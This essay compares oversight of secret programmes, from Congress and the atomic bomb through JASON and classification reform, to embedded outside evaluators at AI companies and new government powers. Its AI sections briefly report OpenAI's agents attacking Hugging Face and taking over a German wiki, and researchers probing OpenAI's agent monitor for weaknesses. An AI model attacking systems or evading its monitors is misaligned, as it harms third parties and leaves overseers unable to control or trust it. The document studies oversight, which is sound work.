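Despite the agreement, Truman learned roughly what the plant was for. In July he wrote to a former Senate colleague that he had heard it was for making "a terrific explosion". He still knew too little to check the spending, even though he could now leak the secret. In March 1944, after more complaints about waste at the plant, he asked to send an investigator. Stimson refused, and in his diary called Truman a nuisance. When Truman became president thirteen months later, Stimson had to explain the whole project to him.

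The only legislators who learned about the bomb in 1944 were three House leaders and four senators. They could have cut off the money, but they heard only from the people asking for it and had no scientists of their own to consult. In 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to publicly object to the hidden funds. That May the Army took him and four colleagues on a tour of Oak Ridge, which satisfied them.

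### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress gave itself far more power over atomic energy. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* says it has been described as one of the most powerful congressional committees in history. It had exclusive jurisdiction over all bills on nuclear power, civilian or military, and was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee insisted on this. From 1951, according to Power Magazine, three of its members also sat on the Senate's appropriations committee when atomic matters came up.

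The Joint Committee therefore passed two of the tests easily, because it could see almost everything and could stop a great deal. It was much less independent. Several members came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee, and many believed strongly in the technology. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb during the secret debate over it. William Borden, who ran its staff, later accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent. The committee did attack the AEC, most publicly in 1949, but largely for lax security and moving too slowly.

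The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also promoted civilian nuclear power. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a catalogue note on the committee's published hearings, credits it with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of the atom. In 1957 the committee produced a law that limited how much reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. Most of Congress also wanted more bombs and reactors in those years, so a different committee might have made similar choices. But the committee's members were the only legislators who knew the facts, and someone who doubted the programme would have had trouble finding an ally among them.

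The committee's exclusive access also left other legislators dependent on it. A 1974 bill file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records that many members of Congress felt poorly informed about nuclear matters, even though the committee issued numerous unclassified reports. The bill would have required the committee to report to Congress every year. That same year, Congress abolished the AEC, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and split those roles between separate agencies. It abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. The statute, reproduced by GovInfo, instead required the new agencies to keep the relevant committees of each house fully and currently informed.

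One drawback of spreading the work is that members who only occasionally deal with nuclear weapons learn less about them. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as one possible model for overseeing intelligence. A new committee should have the same access to secret information, but it would need members who had less to gain from the programmes they oversaw.

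### Waived programmes and cleared advisers

Congress wrote reporting rules for the Pentagon's special access programmes in 1987. The secretary of defense must send the defence committees an annual report that describes each programme, its milestones and its cost. The Pentagon cannot begin a new programme until 30 days after it notifies the committees.

The secretary may omit information from the report if including it would harm national security. He must then give it to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, so perhaps eight people in Congress know about a "waived" programme. They have some control over its funding, but they usually learn about it in a spoken briefing and can seldom ask their own experts whether the briefing makes sense.

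Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003, after a restricted briefing on a secret National Security Agency surveillance programme. He wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" because he could not consult staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy. The programme continued, and the public learned about it from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

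Fuller reports would not solve everything, because legislators can't question a figure that managers have withheld. The worst forecasts for the Navy's A-12 aircraft did not reach even the secretary of defense. Legislators would be better informed if they had a right to hear directly from the cost analysts.

Cleared outside scientists can supply some of the missing expertise. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government since 1960, mainly through summer studies. Members have clearances but keep their university jobs, and the group chooses its own recruits. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its support after JASON refused to accept three members the agency had picked. JASON kept its independence only because another Pentagon office took over the funding.

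JASON has sometimes told officials what they may not have wanted to hear. In a secret 1967 study, four scientists concluded that using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam would be a military mistake, partly because American bases were better targets than enemy forces hidden in the jungle. In 1995, JASON advised that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without even very small test explosions. That August, President Clinton decided to seek a complete ban on tests.

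JASON can't make the government follow its advice, though. In 1966 its members proposed a barrier of electronic sensors as an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, but the government used the sensors and kept bombing. JASON's sponsors also choose most of the questions it studies and decide whether to release its answers. The public did not see the 1967 study until 2003.

### Secrecy as regulation

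In 1997 a commission set up by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the government had far too many secrets for any such overseers to manage. All twelve members signed the report, from the conservative senator Jesse Helms to John Podesta, a former Clinton aide.

The commission's main idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation, one that controls what citizens may know rather than what they must do. Citizens can read an ordinary regulation, complain about it and challenge it in court, but they may not even find out that a secrecy rule exists. Officials face no penalty for classifying a document but may get into trouble for releasing one, so they have an incentive to classify too much.

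The commission's figures showed the scale of the problem:

- About three million people held clearances.
- Officials had classified information some 3.6 million times in 1995.
- Protecting secrets cost the government and its contractors about $5.6 billion that year.
- Around 1.5 billion pages that were more than 25 years old remained classified.

Moynihan's 1998 book *Secrecy* gives an example of agencies treating secrets as their own property. By the late 1940s, Army codebreakers were reading wartime Soviet messages that exposed spies such as Klaus Fuchs. An FBI memorandum from 1949 records that General Omar Bradley, the country's most senior officer, took responsibility for deciding whether to tell the president. Moynihan concluded that Truman never learned the source of the evidence. Other historians doubt this, since Truman could have been told in ways that left no record, but the memorandum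 still shows military officials deciding what their own commander should know.

The commission wanted Congress to pass a law governing classification. Officials would weigh the public's need to know before classifying anything. Most classifications would expire after ten years unless renewed, and nearly all after thirty. An independent office would enforce the rules, and a national centre would coordinate declassification.

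Moynihan's bill never became law. Congress created an advisory board on declassification in 2000, which can recommend releases but not order them, and President Obama established a National Declassification Center in 2009. Congress has since passed some smaller reforms, but not the kind of general statute Moynihan wanted. By 2017 the government was spending more than $18 billion a year on protecting secrets. It adopted proposals for handling old secrets more readily than proposals to limit officials' power to create new ones.

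### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. This is a form of selective secrecy, though commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason than danger for withholding information.

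The terms differ a good deal between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's closest arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes its terms. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two OpenAI pilots, using details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

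| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| May see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of agreed models | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with selected tests and safety documents |
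| May publish | Findings without Anthropic's approval, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

The last restriction on Transluce is the most serious, because outsiders can't test an internal-only model. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which has had the power to delay releases since 2024, will receive the full report. If the committee did nothing about a bad result on an internal model, the public would not know there had been a bad result.

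Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may interview people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter an employee from reporting something in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

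Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to hold them, but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. That assessment seems fair. METR can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

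### How independent are the evaluators?

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher, all from AI safety nonprofits, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Access to a company's records is therefore much less useful to investigators who don't have time to read them.

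In a longer visit, two people from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI let them publish that its monitoring had gaps, which suggests that the company will accept some unwelcome findings.

METR (2026) has also criticised Anthropic, saying in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of its models automating AI research. Anthropic planned to change the report in response. METR accepts no payment for such work, although its *Featured Research* notes that companies give METR access to their models and free use of them.

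That access is valuable enough to influence an evaluator that takes no money. METR acknowledges this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It needs good working relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also let companies leave the pilot silently, so readers would not have known if a company with bad results had withdrawn.

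Anthropic is directly paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from a damning report than METR does.

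### What governments can demand

The companies can change most of these terms whenever they like. On 29 September six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the agreement is not a new law and does not name a common government auditor or set a single testing method. The board committees could stop a dangerous project, but they are part of the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new federal task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

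The UK's AI Security Institute is more independent than METR, since it is part of a government and has its own budget and technical staff. It has tested several companies' models before release and published some of the results. But like METR, it depends on the companies' cooperation, because it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

California has gone further by protecting some of the people who already have access. A law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a catastrophic danger. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way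 to report concerns internally and give each person who reports one a monthly update on the company's response.

This meets only part of what the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for in their 2024 letter. It does not specifically protect someone who goes to the press, and an engineer who finds a danger outside her own job may not qualify. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so an agent quietly entering a government website might not count. The state can still act afterwards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

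Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. A company can't abandon a legally required audit as easily as a voluntary pilot, but this requirement comes too late for the models that companies are training now. The audits will be much less useful if developers can choose lenient auditors or keep the findings to themselves.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act, and in some circumstances those who go public.

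These powers are new, so nobody knows how readily the Commission will use them. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it. Under the EU's code of practice for developers, outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term.

### Cleared overseers or the public

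People who think cleared overseers are enough can point out that the public can't easily judge most secret evidence. A few experts who read the training logs will learn more than millions of people without access to them, and won't help a rival or a terrorist by doing so. People who trust only public scrutiny can reply that the Joint Committee saw nearly everything and still wanted more bombs. They can also cite the two outside researchers with no special access who revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, while the company's own staff kept quiet about it.

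The four tests help to explain why both sides can find good examples. A fault gets fixed only if somebody sees it, is willing to call it a fault, tells the people who can act, and gets them to act. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a fix is their product:

chance of a fix = see × call it a fault × tell × act

With invented figures, three arrangements compare like this:

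| Arrangement | See | Call it a fault | Tell | Act | Chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared overseers who report only in private | 80% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 11% |
| The public, with no inside access | 10% | 90% | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Cleared overseers who publish their conclusions | 80% | 50% | 90% | 60% | 22% |

The third arrangement does best because managers are more likely to act when other people know about the problem. Giving these overseers complete access would raise the chance of a fix only from 22% to 27%. Making them more independent, so that they acknowledged a fault 80% of the time, would raise it to 35%. The figures could easily be different, and publication might make a company show its evaluators less. But an arrangement that is very weak at one step can't make up for it by being excellent at another.

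Transluce accepts that embedded assessments cannot replace public transparency. An evaluator can publish its conclusion, its confidence, and the requests the company refused, usually without revealing anything that would help someone build or misuse a model. METR proposed much of this in October, along with private interviews with staff.

If a company disputes the first team's conclusion and the evidence has to stay secret, the public must still decide whom to believe. A second team with full access could help if neither the company nor the first team chose its members. Los Alamos physicists did roughly this when they questioned Livermore's X-ray laser results. A government could appoint such a team for AI, as the European Commission now has the power to do. But a government that badly wanted its own companies to win a race might choose people who agreed with it.
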